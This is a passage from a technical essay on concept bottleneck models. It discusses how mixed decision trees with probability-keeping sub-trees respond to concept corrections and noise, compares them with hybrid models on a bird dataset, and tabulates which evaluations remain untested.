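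If the sub-tree keeps the probability, the tree's training already resembles training with the full-correction loss. The true concepts decide which leaf each training photograph enters, and the sub-tree learns from the probabilities of the photographs there. Correcting every concept sends a new photograph to its leaf in the same way. The model should therefore predict fairly well after full correction, but nothing prevents partial corrections from making its predictions worse.

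Such a tree fails a strict reading of the localisation condition, because the probability it keeps already determines the rounded concept. Corrections can still help by sending a photograph to the right leaf, which casts some doubt on the claim that benign leakage is necessary for useful corrections.

Noise can also mislead the sub-tree. Suppose it halves every logit, which moves all the probabilities towards 0.5. No rounded concept changes, so concept accuracy stays the same. But three of the four A birds that were above the threshold fall below it, and the number of correct labels at the leaf drops from nine to six. Correcting every concept leaves it at six. MixCEM's approach of ignoring extra information when the predictor is uncertain would not help much here, because the sub-tree uses moderate uncertainty to recognise species B.

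### What confinement offers and which tests remain

The mixed model's advantage is that this damage can occur only at extended leaves, whereas unnamed information can affect every prediction in a hybrid model. Suppose 10% of photographs reach an extended leaf when their concepts are correct. After full correction, a soft split can affect only those photographs' labels, and the other 90% get the same labels whether they are noisy or clean.

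The mixed model gives up accuracy to do this. On the bird dataset, its sequential version gained only 0.9 points over a hard tree, while the hybrid model gained 25.7 points over an independent one. The experiments used different concepts and label predictors, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is large. A hybrid model trained with both correction losses seems better when accuracy matters most, but a mixed tree is better when a user needs to know which predictions may depend on unnamed information.

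The mixed model has passed few of the tests in this section.

| Test | Published evidence for the mixed model |
|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Good on the birds, at about 95%. On the digits, joint training with a low concept weight reduced it to 83% |
| Calibration | Ragkousis and Parbhoo calibrated the sequential version, but do not appear to have reported the remaining error |
| Dependence on the right part of the image | No test found; the explanation of the woodpecker rule remains a guess |
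| Correcting one, several or all concepts | No test found |
| Noisy or otherwise shifted photographs | No test found |

The missing correction test would take little computation. If the sub-trees keep their probabilities, confirming a concept that already rounds to the right value changes nothing, so only the wrong concepts need testing. With 45 bird concepts and an accuracy of 94.8%, a photograph has 2.3 wrong concepts on average. A photograph with three has only eight possible sets of corrections, so for most photographs a researcher could test every set instead of a sample.
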